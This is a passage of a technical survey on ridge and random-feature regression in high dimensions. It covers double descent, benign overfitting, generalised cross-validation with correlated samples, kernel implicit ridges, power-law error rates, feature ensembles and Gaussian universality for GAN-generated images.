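test error ≈ τ²/(1 − d/n),

whatever the values of w and Σ, as long as Σ is invertible.

If d > n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, and the limit λ → 0 selects the one with the smallest norm. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show that gradient descent started from zero arrives at the same vector. For isotropic data κ = γ − 1 and df₂/n = 1/γ, so

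test error ≈ |w|²(1 − 1/γ) + τ²/(1 − 1/γ).

With |w|² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, the two formulas give the middle row of this table. The last row uses the best ridge for each column.

| d/n | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ridge | 0.50 | 2.50 | infinite | 2.84 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Best ridge | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.06 |

Without a ridge penalty, the error peaks at the interpolation threshold d = n, where the model first has enough coefficients to fit every target exactly, and then falls. Belkin and colleagues observed such curves in neural networks and random forests in 2018 and named the pattern double descent.

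The peak occurs because at d = n there is only one exact fit and some eigenvalues of Σ̂ are close to zero, so fitting the label noise along those directions requires very large coefficients. When d is larger, the fit can spread the same correction over more coordinates. For d > n, Hastie and colleagues calculate that the expected squared norm of β̂ is |w|²/γ + τ²/(γ − 1). In the example, this squared norm falls from 3.4 at d/n = 1.1 to 0.75 at d/n = 2. Atanasov and colleagues describe the same effect through the self-induced ridge, without which the error would stay infinite for every d > n.

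The second descent depends on measuring model size by the number of coefficients, because the norm peaks along with the error. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, plot the test error of random-feature models against the norm of the fitted coefficients rather than their number. They find the usual U-shaped curve below the threshold, while above it the error rises with the norm. They do not argue that the norm is the best measure of capacity, and at equal norm the larger models still have the lower error.

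Read from right to left, the table follows a single problem with fixed d as the sample grows. Going from n = d/2 to n = d doubles the data and takes the error of the ridgeless fit from 1.00 to infinity. Read from left to right it is less natural, because changing d changes the problem itself, as Bach objects to earlier analyses. Bach's alternative is to keep the data and the target fixed and to regress on p random linear combinations of the d coordinates. For p < n the test error is

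[κ_p wᵀΣ(Σ + κ_p I)⁻¹w + τ²] / (1 − p/n), where df₁(κ_p) = p.

As p grows, κ_p falls and the numerator shrinks, but the denominator shrinks too. The error can therefore fall before it rises to infinity at p = n. Beyond p = n, it falls towards the ridgeless error of the full d-dimensional problem.

In the isotropic table, the error in the second descent never falls below the errors at small d/n. Hastie and colleagues give two settings in which larger models do better. In the first, the target also depends on unobserved coordinates, which act as additional label noise. If each added coordinate captures enough of the missing part, the lowest error can lie beyond d = n. In the second, the observed coordinates are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that determine the target. Adding coordinates averages out the measurement noise, so the error falls steadily past d = n and is lowest when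 d is many times n.

A peak can also occur without label noise, which matters for denoising because its targets have almost none. Atanasov and colleagues consider covariances with a group of strong directions and a much larger group of weak ones that the fit cannot yet learn. The part of the target that depends on the weak directions acts as label noise, and their total variance divided by n acts as an additional ridge. For example, suppose there are n strong directions of variance 1, and weak directions that hold 1% of the input variance but a fifth of the target's variance. With λ = 0 and no label noise (τ² = 0), this problem reproduces the λ = 0.01 row of the first table, with a test error of 1.43.

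### Removing the peak

The error in the last row of the table above rises smoothly with d/n, without a peak. At d = n, a ridge of 0.25 reduces the error from infinity to 0.64. The ridge matters less far from this threshold, and at d = 4n it reduces the error only from 1.08 to 1.06. So in this setting double descent comes from too little regularisation, and a tuned model does not show it. Hastie and colleagues prove that for isotropic data the best ridge is always positive and beats the ridgeless fit. The same holds if the target is spread evenly over the eigenvectors of Σ.

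It can fail if the target depends mainly on the high-variance directions. The test error depends on λ only through κ, and when d > n, the smallest κ that any λ ≥ 0 can give is its value at λ = 0. If that value is larger than the κ that minimizes test error, any positive λ increases the error. In the model with hidden variables, Hastie and colleagues find that the best λ is zero once d is large enough.

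### When an exact fit to noisy labels is harmless

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy targets exactly and still predicting almost as well as possible. When d > n, an exact fit has df₁ = n, and label noise adds τ²·df₂/(n − df₂) to the test error. This term is small only if df₂ is far below n while df₁ equals n, and Bach notes that this happens only for particular spectra.

Because df₂ squares each direction's contribution to df₁, it is far smaller than df₁ only if most of df₁ comes from very many directions that each contribute a little. For example, let n = 1,000, with 10 strong directions of variance 1 that determine the target, and 100,000 weak directions whose variances are equal and add up to 10. Then κ ≈ 0.01 and df₂ ≈ 20. The model fits all 1,000 noisy targets exactly, but it fits the noise using weak directions that hardly affect predictions on new inputs. Its test error is therefore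 only about 2% above the minimum of τ², plus a shrinkage error of 0.0001|w|².

With 2,000 weak directions instead of 100,000 and the same total variance, df₂ is about 500 and the test error doubles to 2τ². The total variance of the weak directions must also be small compared with n, because κ is roughly that total divided by n. If the 100,000 weak variances added up to 1,000 instead of 10, κ would be about 1, and the shrinkage error would rise to a quarter of |w|².

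Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, prove conditions of this kind at finite sample size. Order the eigenvalues s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … of Σ and, for the tail after the k-th, define two effective ranks:

r_k = ∑_{i>k} s_i / s_{k+1} and R_k = (∑_{i>k} s_i)² / ∑_{i>k} s_i².

If the tail consists of N equal eigenvalues, both ranks equal N. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is small compared with n, the contribution of the label noise lies between two constant multiples of

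τ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

This agrees with the formula in terms of df₂. When κ is far above the tail eigenvalues and far below the others, df₂/n is close to k/n + n/R_k. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, this is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the 2% found above.

Few spectra satisfy these conditions if Σ stays fixed while n grows. Bartlett and colleagues show that in infinite dimension, eigenvalues of the form k^(−α) (ln(k+1))^(−β) are benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, which is barely fast enough decay for their sum to be finite. A plain power law k^(−α) with α > 1 is not benign. In that case df₁ is proportional to κ^(−1/α), so df₂ = (1 − 1/α)df₁, and the amplifying factor at df₁ = n is α. An exact fit with α = 1.5 therefore turns a label noise of τ² into at least 1.5τ², however large the sample. Atanasov and colleagues note that the covariances of image datasets often follow power laws, so moderate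 noise amplification that persists as n grows is the more realistic case for images.

Benign overfitting is more common when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a covariance with rapidly decaying eigenvalues plus a small equal variance in every direction, which provides the many weak directions.

These results assume that the target is a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the smallest-norm exact fit generally does not converge to the best linear predictor, even when the spectrum of Σ meets the conditions. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), much less is known outside linear regression, even for linear classification.

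### Estimating the test error from the training data

The test-error formula requires Σ, w and τ², which a practitioner does not know. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), a method from the 1970s, needs only the training data. It follows from the same removal of one sample that produced the equation for κ. Let β̂₋ᵢ be the ridge solution with the i-th example left out of both sums. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the exact identity

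y_i − x_iᵀβ̂ = (y_i − x_iᵀβ̂₋ᵢ)/(1 + q_i).

The left side is the residual on a training example. On the right is the residual of a model that never saw that example, which is as large on average as the residual on new data. All the q_i are close to a single value q with 1 + q = κ/λ. Squaring and averaging therefore gives

training error ≈ (λ/κ)² × test error.

Since λ/κ = 1 − df₁/n, and the sample value Tr[Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹] estimates df₁, the estimate of the test error is

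GCV = training error / (1 − Tr[Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹]/n)².

At n = d and λ = 0.1, the training error is 0.050 and df₁/n is 0.73, so the GCV estimate of the test error is 0.050/0.27² ≈ 0.69. This matches the true test error, which is about fourteen times the training error.

Minimising GCV over λ is a practical way to tune the ridge. Hastie and colleagues prove that its close relative, leave-one-out cross-validation, gives the best ridge in the proportional limit. GCV works even for models that fit the data exactly. As λ goes to zero with d > n, the training error and the GCV denominator both vanish, but their ratio approaches a finite value. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove for kernel regression that the GCV estimate remains accurate down to λ = 0.

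The derivation assumes that x_i and ε_i are independent of the other examples. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) studies correlated examples, as in a time series. The inputs are Gaussian, and the covariance between coordinate i of example t and coordinate j of example s is Σ_ij K_ts, where the n × n matrix K describes the correlations between examples. When these correlations decay exponentially with the time between examples, GCV matches the true test error at a correlation length of 0.01 time steps. At a length of 100, it underestimates the error, because a model fitted without example i is still fitted to that example's near neighbours. An earlier correction by Altman, which allows for correlated label noise but not for correlated inputs, overestimates the error.

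The same problem arises in a diffusion model's training loss, which uses m noised copies of each of n images. The copies of one image are not independent, so leaving out one copy does not test the model on a new image.

Atanasov and colleagues derive a corrected estimator, CorrGCV, which multiplies the training error by

(κ/λ) · k₁/(k₁ − k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the degrees of freedom of K, defined like df₁ and df₂ but with a second effective ridge. Correlations also raise κ itself above the value for independent samples. If K is the identity, the expression reduces to ordinary GCV. In their simulations CorrGCV tracks the test error at both correlation lengths, and under strong correlation it is the only estimator they tried that finds the best ridge. It requires K, which one can estimate for a time series whose statistics do not change over time.

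CorrGCV also requires the label noise to have the same correlations as the inputs, and the new data to have the same covariance as the training data. If either condition fails, the training error is not proportional to the test error, and no factor computed from the inputs can correct the estimate. Independent label noise on correlated inputs is especially harmful. In ridgeless regression with d > n, it multiplies the noise part of the test error by the average eigenvalue of K⁻¹, which is about 100 at a correlation length of 100. When the noise has the same correlations as the inputs, the double-descent peak is milder at any positive ridge, but the error at n = d still diverges as the ridge goes to zero.

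## Random-feature and kernel regression

The formulas for ridge regression also cover some nonlinear models, because a model can be nonlinear in its input and still linear in the coefficients it fits. The simplest such model that resembles a neural network is the random-feature model, a two-layer network

f(x) = (1/√p) ∑ a_j φ(θ_jᵀx).

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear activation function, such as the ReLU φ(t) = max(t, 0), and the p vectors θ_j are random, with length close to 1. Training keeps the θ_j fixed and fits only the coefficients a_j, by ridge regression with the penalty λ‖a‖². Rahimi and Recht proposed the model in 2007 as an approximation to kernel regression that takes less computation. Theorists now use it as a solvable, simplified model of wide neural networks, including those in diffusion models. As in Bach's regression on random combinations of the coordinates, the number of coefficients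 p can change while the data and the target stay the same.

### Nonlinear features as a linear part plus noise

Gaussian equivalence replaces each nonlinear feature with a simpler one,

φ(θ_jᵀx) → μ₀ + μ₁ θ_jᵀx + v z_j,

where the z_j are standard Gaussian numbers, independent of x and of each other. Suppose x is an isotropic Gaussian vector, so that each θ_jᵀx is a standard Gaussian number G. The coefficients are then

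μ₀ = E[φ(G)], μ₁ = E[Gφ(G)], v² = E[φ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

The function μ₀ + μ₁G is the best linear approximation to φ(G), and v² is the variance that this approximation does not explain. For the ReLU, μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Both E[Gφ(G)] and E[φ(G)²] are half of E[G²], so μ₁ = 0.5 and v² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 ≈ 0.091. The linear part accounts for about 73% of the variance of a ReLU feature.

Hermite polynomials explain why the replacement works. They have increasing degree, starting with h₀(g) = 1, h₁(g) = g and h₂(g) = (g² − 1)/√2. For a standard Gaussian g, they are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1. An activation function is a weighted sum of them, ∑ c_ℓ h_ℓ(g), with c₀ = μ₀, c₁ = μ₁ and v² = c₂² + c₃² + …. For the ReLU, c₂² ≈ 0.080 makes up most of v².

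If two standard Gaussians have correlation r, their ℓ-th Hermite polynomials have correlation r^ℓ, and polynomials of different degrees have none. The inputs to features j and k have correlation r = θ_jᵀθ_k, which is of order 1/√d. The covariance of the two features is therefore

μ₁² r + c₂² r² + c₃² r³ + ….

At d = 3,072, r is about 0.018 and r² is about 0.0003, so the linear term dominates the covariance between two different features. For a feature's covariance with itself, r = 1, so all of v² is included. The nonlinear part therefore has the covariance of independent noise, with variance v² in every feature and almost no correlation between features.

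The r² terms are small, but there are p² of them, so they could still matter together. Their average, 1/d, affects only one direction in feature space. The deviations from that average vary in sign and form a matrix with operator norm of order √p/d, which tends to zero when p grows in proportion to d.

The equivalence holds for the eigenvalue distribution of the features, the training error and the test error. It does not hold for individual features, because a ReLU feature is never negative and its Gaussian replacement often is. The "noise" z_j is an exact function of x, but a regression with n and p of order d cannot exploit this dependence. The equivalence also fails once training has aligned the θ_j with the target.

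Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, proved the equivalence for the test error of ridge regression, with x and θ_j uniform on a sphere. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette proved it for arbitrary labels with the training and test inputs held fixed, provided the features have mean zero and the feature matrices stay bounded. Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, extended it to networks with several random layers, where the replacement applies to each layer and each adds its own noise. Their proof covers ridge regression on targets that come from a network with the same random layers. They offer a conjecture for other convex losses and other targets, and their simulations support it.

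### One correction for the sample and one for the width

As the width grows without bound, the model becomes kernel regression on a fixed feature vector ψ(x). The kernel ψ(x)ᵀψ(x′) is the average of φ(θᵀx)φ(θᵀx′) over random θ. From here on, Σ is E[ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ], df₁ and df₂ are its degrees of freedom, and the target is wᵀψ(x). For general inputs, Gaussian equivalence treats the p random features as p random Gaussian combinations of the coordinates of ψ(x), divided by √p.

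The equation for the effective ridge then applies twice. Hold the p combinations fixed. The features have some p × p covariance matrix, and fitting them from n samples raises the ridge from λ to κ₁, as in linear regression. But that covariance matrix is itself random. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of a sample covariance built from p draws of a vector with covariance Σ, one draw for each feature. A second correction, with p in place of n, therefore raises κ₁ to κ₂:

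κ₁ = λ / (1 − df₁(κ₂)/n),

κ₂ = κ₁ / (1 − df₁(κ₂)/p).

Substituting one equation into the other gives κ₂ = λ / [(1 − df₁/n)(1 − df₁/p)], which is symmetric in n and p.

The test error requires the two-point equivalent twice as well. In the form that Defilippis and colleagues prove, with df₁ and df₂ taken at κ₂, it is

test error ≈ [κ₂² wᵀΣ(Σ + κ₂I)⁻²w + χ κ₂² wᵀΣ²(Σ + κ₂I)⁻²w + τ²] / (1 − Υ),

χ = Tr[Σ(Σ + κ₂I)⁻²] / (p − df₂),

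Υ = (p/n) [(1 − κ₁/κ₂)² + (κ₁/κ₂)² df₂/(p − df₂)].

Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, write the same formula in a way that is easier to read. Define two errors and a weight between 0 and 1:

S = κ₂² wᵀΣ(Σ + κ₂I)⁻²w, A = κ₂ wᵀΣ(Σ + κ₂I)⁻¹w, ρ = (p − df₁)/(p − df₂).

Then

test error ≈ [ρS + (1 − ρ)A + τ²] / (1 − [ρ df₂ + (1 − ρ) df₁]/n).

S is the shrinkage error from ordinary ridge regression. A is larger than S, and with unlimited data it becomes the part of the target that p random features cannot represent. When p is very large, ρ is 1 and the formula reduces to the ridge formula.

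Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette similarly describe the test error at finite width as that of kernel regression with a larger ridge, plus a variance from the random weights.

### The peak at p = n

Without a ridge, the formula reduces to two short expressions. If p < n, then df₁(κ₂) = p and

test error ≈ (A + τ²) / (1 − p/n).

This is Bach's formula for regression on p random combinations of the coordinates, now with nonlinear features. If p > n, then df₁(κ₂) = n, whatever the width, and

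test error ≈ kernel error + (A + τ²) / (p/n − 1),

where the kernel error is that of ridgeless kernel regression on the same n examples.

The table gives the result for ReLU features, isotropic inputs with n = 3d, and a linear target of variance 1 without label noise.

| p/n | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.63 | infinite | 1.48 | 0.17 | 0.044 | 0.028 |

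Mei and Montanari simulated this setting with an almost vanishing ridge, at several dimensions d, and found excellent agreement with their formula.

The error diverges at p = n even though the labels contain no noise. The part of the target that the random features miss acts as label noise, as the unlearned weak directions do in linear regression, and appears in the formulas as A beside τ². Mei and Montanari define bias as all the error that remains without label noise, and prove that both this bias and the variance diverge at p = n. With a small positive ridge λ, the peak is finite and its height is proportional to 1/√λ.

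With too few features, some error remains no matter how much data is used. At p = n/2, the width is 1.5d and A is 0.31, which the factor 1/(1 − p/n) doubles to give an error of 0.62. With unlimited data at the same width, the error would still be 0.31.

Beyond the peak, the error falls steadily towards its kernel value, so the widest model is best. Hastie and colleagues needed unobserved or noisily measured variables to get this behaviour from linear regression, but Mei and Montanari obtain it from a linear target without them, with or without label noise. When the ridge penalty is optimal for each width, the peak disappears and the error decreases over the whole range of p.

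### The ridge inside a kernel

The kernel error in the last column of the table is small although the fit has no ridge and passes exactly through all n targets. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, supplies the explanation. Kernel regression depends on the inputs through the n × n matrix of kernel values k(x_iᵀx_j/d), where k is a smooth function. For isotropic data, this matrix is close to

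[k(0) + k″(0)/(2d)] 𝟏𝟏ᵀ + k′(0) XXᵀ/d + [k(1) − k(0) − k′(0)] I,

where 𝟏 is the vector of n ones and X has the training inputs as rows. The difference between the two matrices tends to zero in operator norm, so all the eigenvalues match.

The proof Taylor-expands each entry of the kernel matrix. Two different examples are nearly orthogonal in high dimension, so x_iᵀx_j/d is of order 1/√d, and off the diagonal k is close to its tangent line at zero. On the diagonal, x_iᵀx_i/d is close to 1, where the tangent line is off by k(1) − k(0) − k′(0). The second-order terms need more care because the sum of their n² squared deviations from the mean does not vanish. El Karoui uses the trace of the fourth power to show that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these deviations still vanishes.

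Kernel ridge regression adds nλ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. The identity term in the expansion therefore acts exactly like a ridge, although nobody put one there. In the ReLU kernel, k(0) = μ₀², k′(0) = μ₁² and the identity term is v². For a target with mean zero, kernel regression with penalty λ then makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with penalty

γ(v² + nλ)/μ₁².

With λ = 0 this is 0.36γ. The fitted function is nearly linear everywhere except close to the training inputs, where its nonlinear part makes up the difference between the linear fit and the target.

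In the earlier example with n = d, |w|² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, the ridgeless linear fit had infinite test error. The ReLU kernel also fits every noisy label exactly, but its test error is about 0.65, compared with 0.64 for the best linear ridge fit.

Adding an explicit ridge increases the error if the kernel's implicit ridge already exceeds γτ²/|w|², the best penalty for the linear fit. This happens when the signal-to-noise ratio |w|²/τ² exceeds μ₁²/v², which is 2.75 for the ReLU. Mei and Montanari's longer expression for the critical ratio in very wide random-feature models simplifies to μ₁²/v².

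El Karoui warns that the result depends on the random vectors in the model having nearly the same length and being nearly orthogonal to each other. Real datasets need not have these properties.

### How many samples a nonlinear target needs

When n and p are of order d, the fit is nearly linear and cannot learn the nonlinear part of the target. Mei and Montanari show that this part has the same effect as label noise of equal variance. They simulated three problems with n = 300 and d = 100. In the first, the target is x₁ and the labels have noise of variance 0.5. The other two have noiseless labels and targets x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, whose nonlinear parts also have variance 0.5. The three test errors are almost the same at every width. The proof treats the nonlinear part as a random function, so it does not strictly cover these simulations, which use fixed functions.

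The kernel's eigenvalues determine how many samples it takes to learn a polynomial of higher degree. There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! independent polynomials of degree ℓ in d variables. The kernel divides the variance c_ℓ² among them, so each has an eigenvalue of about c_ℓ² ℓ!/d^ℓ. A fit captures only directions with eigenvalues above κ. Without a nominal ridge, κ is roughly the total variance of the unlearned directions divided by n. A fit therefore learns the polynomials of degree ℓ when n is much larger than d^ℓ/ℓ!, and the higher degrees act as a ridge.

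At d = 3,072 there are 3,072 independent linear functions and about 4.7 million quadratic ones. With 50,000 isotropic examples, kernel regression would learn the linear part of a target accurately but hardly any of the quadratic part. Images have most of their variance in a few directions, so kernel regression can learn quadratic functions of those directions from far fewer examples.

Sample size and width limit random-feature regression in the same way. Mei and Montanari cite a theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues for the case where the number of samples n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with a margin on either side, where d is the input dimension. The model then fits only the part of the target of polynomial degree ℓ or less, even with unlimited width. The same limit applies when the number of features p lies in that range and the number of samples is unlimited.

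When n is of order d^ℓ, kernel regression learns only some of the degree-ℓ part. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) reports that, in this regime, a kernel made of the degree-ℓ polynomials alone has a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. Learning the degree-ℓ part therefore resembles linear regression with about d^ℓ/ℓ! coordinates. The error can peak again, but the higher-degree terms of the kernel act as a ridge that keeps the peak finite.

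Misiakiewicz and Saeed tested the kernel formula across several of these stages. They drew inputs uniformly from a sphere in 24 dimensions, where there are 299 independent quadratic functions and 2,576 independent cubic ones. The formula matched the test errors of three ridgeless kernels at sample sizes from 2 to 20,000.

### Error rates for power-law spectra

A power law often describes the kernel eigenvalues of real data better, since they do not form such clear groups. Defilippis and colleagues assume that the k-th eigenvalue of Σ is k^(−α), with α > 1, and that the k-th direction contributes k^(−1−2αr) to the variance of the target. A larger r puts more of this variance in the leading directions, which makes the target easier to learn. The width p and the ridge penalty λ scale with the sample size n as p = n^q and λ = n^(−b).

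The fit then uses about n^m directions, where m is the smallest of b/α, q and 1. In other words, the ridge, the width or the sample sets the limit. Up to constants, the excess error is the sum of three powers of n:

- n^(−2αm·min(r, 1)), from the part of the target that the fit misses or shrinks;
- n^(m − q − 2αm·min(r, 1/2)), from the random choice of features;
- τ² n^(m − 1), from label noise.

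Using more directions reduces the first term but increases the third. The two balance at m = 1/(2α·min(r, 1) + 1), where the error falls as n^(m − 1). No choice of ridge and width gives a faster rate when there is label noise.

The second term determines how many features this rate requires. For r between 1/2 and 1, the number of features must grow at least as fast as n^(1 − αm). For example, α = 1.5 and r = 0.8 give an error of order n^(−0.71) with about n^0.56 features. If all constants are 1, that is roughly 2,300 features at n = 1,000,000, while an earlier bound by Rudi and Rosasco required n^0.62, or about 5,100. A random-feature model can thus have far fewer features than samples and still reach the optimal rate, if the ridge is large enough to suppress the noise.

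Ruben and colleagues estimated both exponents for ReLU features on two image datasets, each reduced to two classes. They found α ≈ 1.33 and r ≈ 0.038 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and α ≈ 1.46 and r ≈ 0.14 for MNIST. Such small values of r mean the targets are hard to learn. When the number of features p limits performance, the error falls as p^(−2αr), so doubling p lowers it by about 7% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on MNIST. Halving the error on CIFAR-10 would take nearly a thousand times as many features.

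### Comparison with image data

Defilippis and colleagues applied their formula to 300 Fashion-MNIST images, using random features built from the error function. The predicted test error closely follows the simulations as p varies, for several values of the ridge. Their theorem does not cover this case because it requires a concentration inequality that many nonlinear features violate.

The formula also remained accurate in tests with features whose weights θ_j all lean towards one direction that overlaps with the target, once Σ was computed from those features. Earlier work had shown that a single step of training the first layer produces such weights, so the formula can describe a network after a small amount of first-layer training. It does not predict how further training would change Σ.

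Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette report a close match between predicted and measured error on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 1,500 training images, 1,000 test images and a sine activation. This test is less demanding because their formula takes the actual training and test images as given and averages only over the random weights. It confirms Gaussian equivalence for the features but does not show that one can use the population alone to predict the error on a new sample of images.

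Ruben and colleagues predicted the error from the population eigenvalues and target coefficients of the infinite-width kernel for two-class CIFAR-10. They compared these predictions with the errors of ReLU models of various widths and sample sizes, over 50 runs in part of the comparison. The predictions match across a wide range of ridge values, including those where the error peaks.

### Splitting the features among several models

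To reduce variance, one might divide a budget of M features among K independent models and average their predictions, rather than train a single wide model. The K models train on the same n examples and differ only in their random weights, so averaging divides the variance from the weights by K and leaves the rest of the error unchanged.

Ruben and colleagues prove that dividing a fixed total of M random features among K models never reduces the error if the ridge is tuned optimally for each K. The lowest achievable error rises with K, so a single model is best. Making one model K times wider, with the ridge adjusted to keep the bias the same, reduces the weight variance by more than a factor of K.

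In the ridgeless case with M/K > n, the formula for p > n shows the size of the loss. The weight variance of one model of width p is (A + τ²)/(p/n − 1), so the ensemble has

test error ≈ kernel error + (A + τ²) / (M/n − K).

In the table's ReLU example with M = 10n, the error is 0.044 for a single model, 0.057 for five models of width 2n, and 0.17 for nine models. With ten models, each has width n and the error diverges. When M is much larger than Kn, the error depends almost entirely on the total M, so splitting M across K models raises the error only slightly and lets the models train in parallel.

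When each model has fewer features than there are samples, the loss depends on the target. If each model's width grows as M^g, then g = 1 means a fixed number of models, and g = 0 means a growing number of models of fixed width. For hard targets, with r below 1/2, the error falls as M^(−2αrg), so the exponent at g = 1/2 is half that at g = 1. CIFAR-10 and MNIST are both hard in this sense, and their measured exponents agree with the prediction. For easier targets with α near 1, the exponent hardly changes once g passes a threshold, and an ensemble performs almost as well as a single model.

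In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 features in total, the best error rises with K for every sample size, though only slightly while each model has more features than there are training examples. The ensembles' one practical advantage is that they stay close to their best error over a wider range of ridge values.

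## Whether Gaussian predictions hold for images and generated data

The regression formulas use only the covariance Σ and a few facts about the target, so they predict the same error for photographs as for Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, although the two look nothing alike. Statisticians call this property Gaussian universality, but they use the term for claims of very different strength.

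The weakest claim is that the resolvent (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ has the same deterministic equivalent for both kinds of data. A stronger claim is that ridge regression has the same test error on both. The strongest claim is that the errors also match for other losses, such as the logistic loss in classification, and for other measures of error, such as the fraction of misclassified images.

### What each claim requires of the data

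The leave-one-out derivation of the resolvent's deterministic equivalent requires the quadratic forms xᵀMx to stay close to their means, but the coordinates of x do not have to be independent.

Schröder and colleagues stress that the ridge test error also depends on the eigenvectors of Σ̂, but for a linear target with independent noise, the two-point equivalent already accounts for this dependence. The linear denoiser is an even simpler case because its error depends only on Σ̂ and Σ.

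Real labels are not a linear function plus independent noise. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) shows that a Gaussian model of them needs the covariance of the features, the average squared label, and the average product of the label with each feature. Any linear rule that reproduces all the labels leads to the same prediction, whatever features the rule uses. The part of the label that is not linear in the features again counts as label noise.

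Classification error depends on more than second moments. Suppose the label s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fitted model's output is 2s + z, where z is standard Gaussian noise. The sign of the output is wrong 2.3% of the time. Now let s be standard Gaussian and the label be its sign. The means and covariances of s and the output stay the same, and the best linear prediction of s from the output still has a mean squared error of 0.2. But the sign of the output is now wrong 14.8% of the time, because a Gaussian s is often close to zero, where a little noise flips the sign.

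### Why the output of a generator concentrates

A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. If z is a standard Gaussian vector and f is a real-valued L-Lipschitz function, then f(z) differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−t²/(2L²)), a bound that does not depend on the dimension of z.

*Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that Lipschitz functions of Gaussian vectors concentrate to study generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a Gaussian vector into an image in one pass. Linear layers, convolutions, pooling and ReLU activations are all Lipschitz, so their composition is too, and the generated images concentrate. A trained classifier network is built from the same kinds of layers, so the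 features it computes from these images also concentrate.

A second property of Gaussian vectors bounds the fluctuations of quadratic forms. The variance of f(z) is at most the mean squared length of its gradient. If x = G(z) and G is L-Lipschitz, the gradient of xᵀMx with respect to z has length at most 2L‖Mx‖, so the standard deviation of xᵀMx is at most 2L times the operator norm of M times √(E‖x‖²). For fixed L this is of order √d, the same order as in the Hanson–Wright inequality.

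The argument fails if L grows with the size of the network. GAN training often includes spectral normalisation, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. Seddik and colleagues prove that this normalisation keeps L bounded in a simplified model where training is a random walk in the weights.

The number k of latent variables (the coordinates of z) sets another limit. The total variance of the image is at most L²k, so a generator with 100 latent variables and 3,072 pixels of variance 1 must have L ≥ 5.5. The bound on the standard deviation of ‖x‖² is then at least 20% of the mean, and adding pixels does not lower this percentage. Gaussian predictions may still hold for generators with so few latent variables, but this argument does not explain why.

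### One Gaussian for each class

Seddik and colleagues prove a deterministic equivalent for concentrated data from a fixed number of classes. It depends only on the mean and second moments of each class, so the matching Gaussian model is a mixture with one Gaussian per class. If the classes are equally common, have mean zero and have covariances C_1, …, C_K, their result in the present notation is

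(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ ((1/K) ∑ C_j/(1 + q_j) + λI)⁻¹, with q_j ≈ Tr[C_j(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹]/n.

Each class has its own q_j, whereas the derivation for a single population assumed one common value.

This changes the predictions even for ridge regression. Suppose half the examples have covariance 0.2I and the other half 1.8I, as in a dataset where half the images have three times the contrast of the rest. The overall covariance is then the identity. With n = d and λ = 0.1, a single Gaussian gives κ ≈ 0.37, while the mixture formula gives κ ≈ 0.56. The linear denoiser's average shrinkage factor falls from 0.73 to 0.64, so even the weakest claim for a single Gaussian is false in this case.

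To test the theorem, Seddik and colleagues generated images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers with BigGAN, a large GAN. They passed 1,500 images through three standard classifier networks and compared the resulting features with a Gaussian mixture. For each, they computed the matrix of inner products between examples, and the eigenvalues and two leading eigenvectors agree closely. They also agree for real photographs of the same three classes, even though the Lipschitz argument does not cover real photographs. These comparisons support the claim about the resolvent but do not measure test errors.

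### Regression and classification on GAN images

In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) study a different class of models, networks with a few hidden units. They train such a network on generated images, with labels that a second network computes from the latent vector. The test error depends on the images only through the inputs to the hidden units, which are a few weighted sums of pixels. If these sums are jointly Gaussian, their covariances determine the error.

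For a one-layer generator, Goldt and colleagues prove that the sums are approximately Gaussian if the learned weights do not line up with a few directions that can be computed from the generator. For a random generator with ReLU activations, the only such direction is the one that weights every pixel equally. The theorem allows strong correlations among a small subset of pixels, which earlier results excluded. The equivalence is a conjecture for deep generators and for weights trained on the same data.

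The experiments support the conjecture. For a two-layer network that sees each example once, the equations predict the test error throughout training, and the predictions match simulations on images from GANs and normalizing flows trained on CIFAR-10. A related formula for fitting the last layer on a fixed dataset matches simulations with a GAN trained on CIFAR-100. In all these tests the labelling network has random weights, so the label has no particular connection to any non-Gaussian feature of the images.

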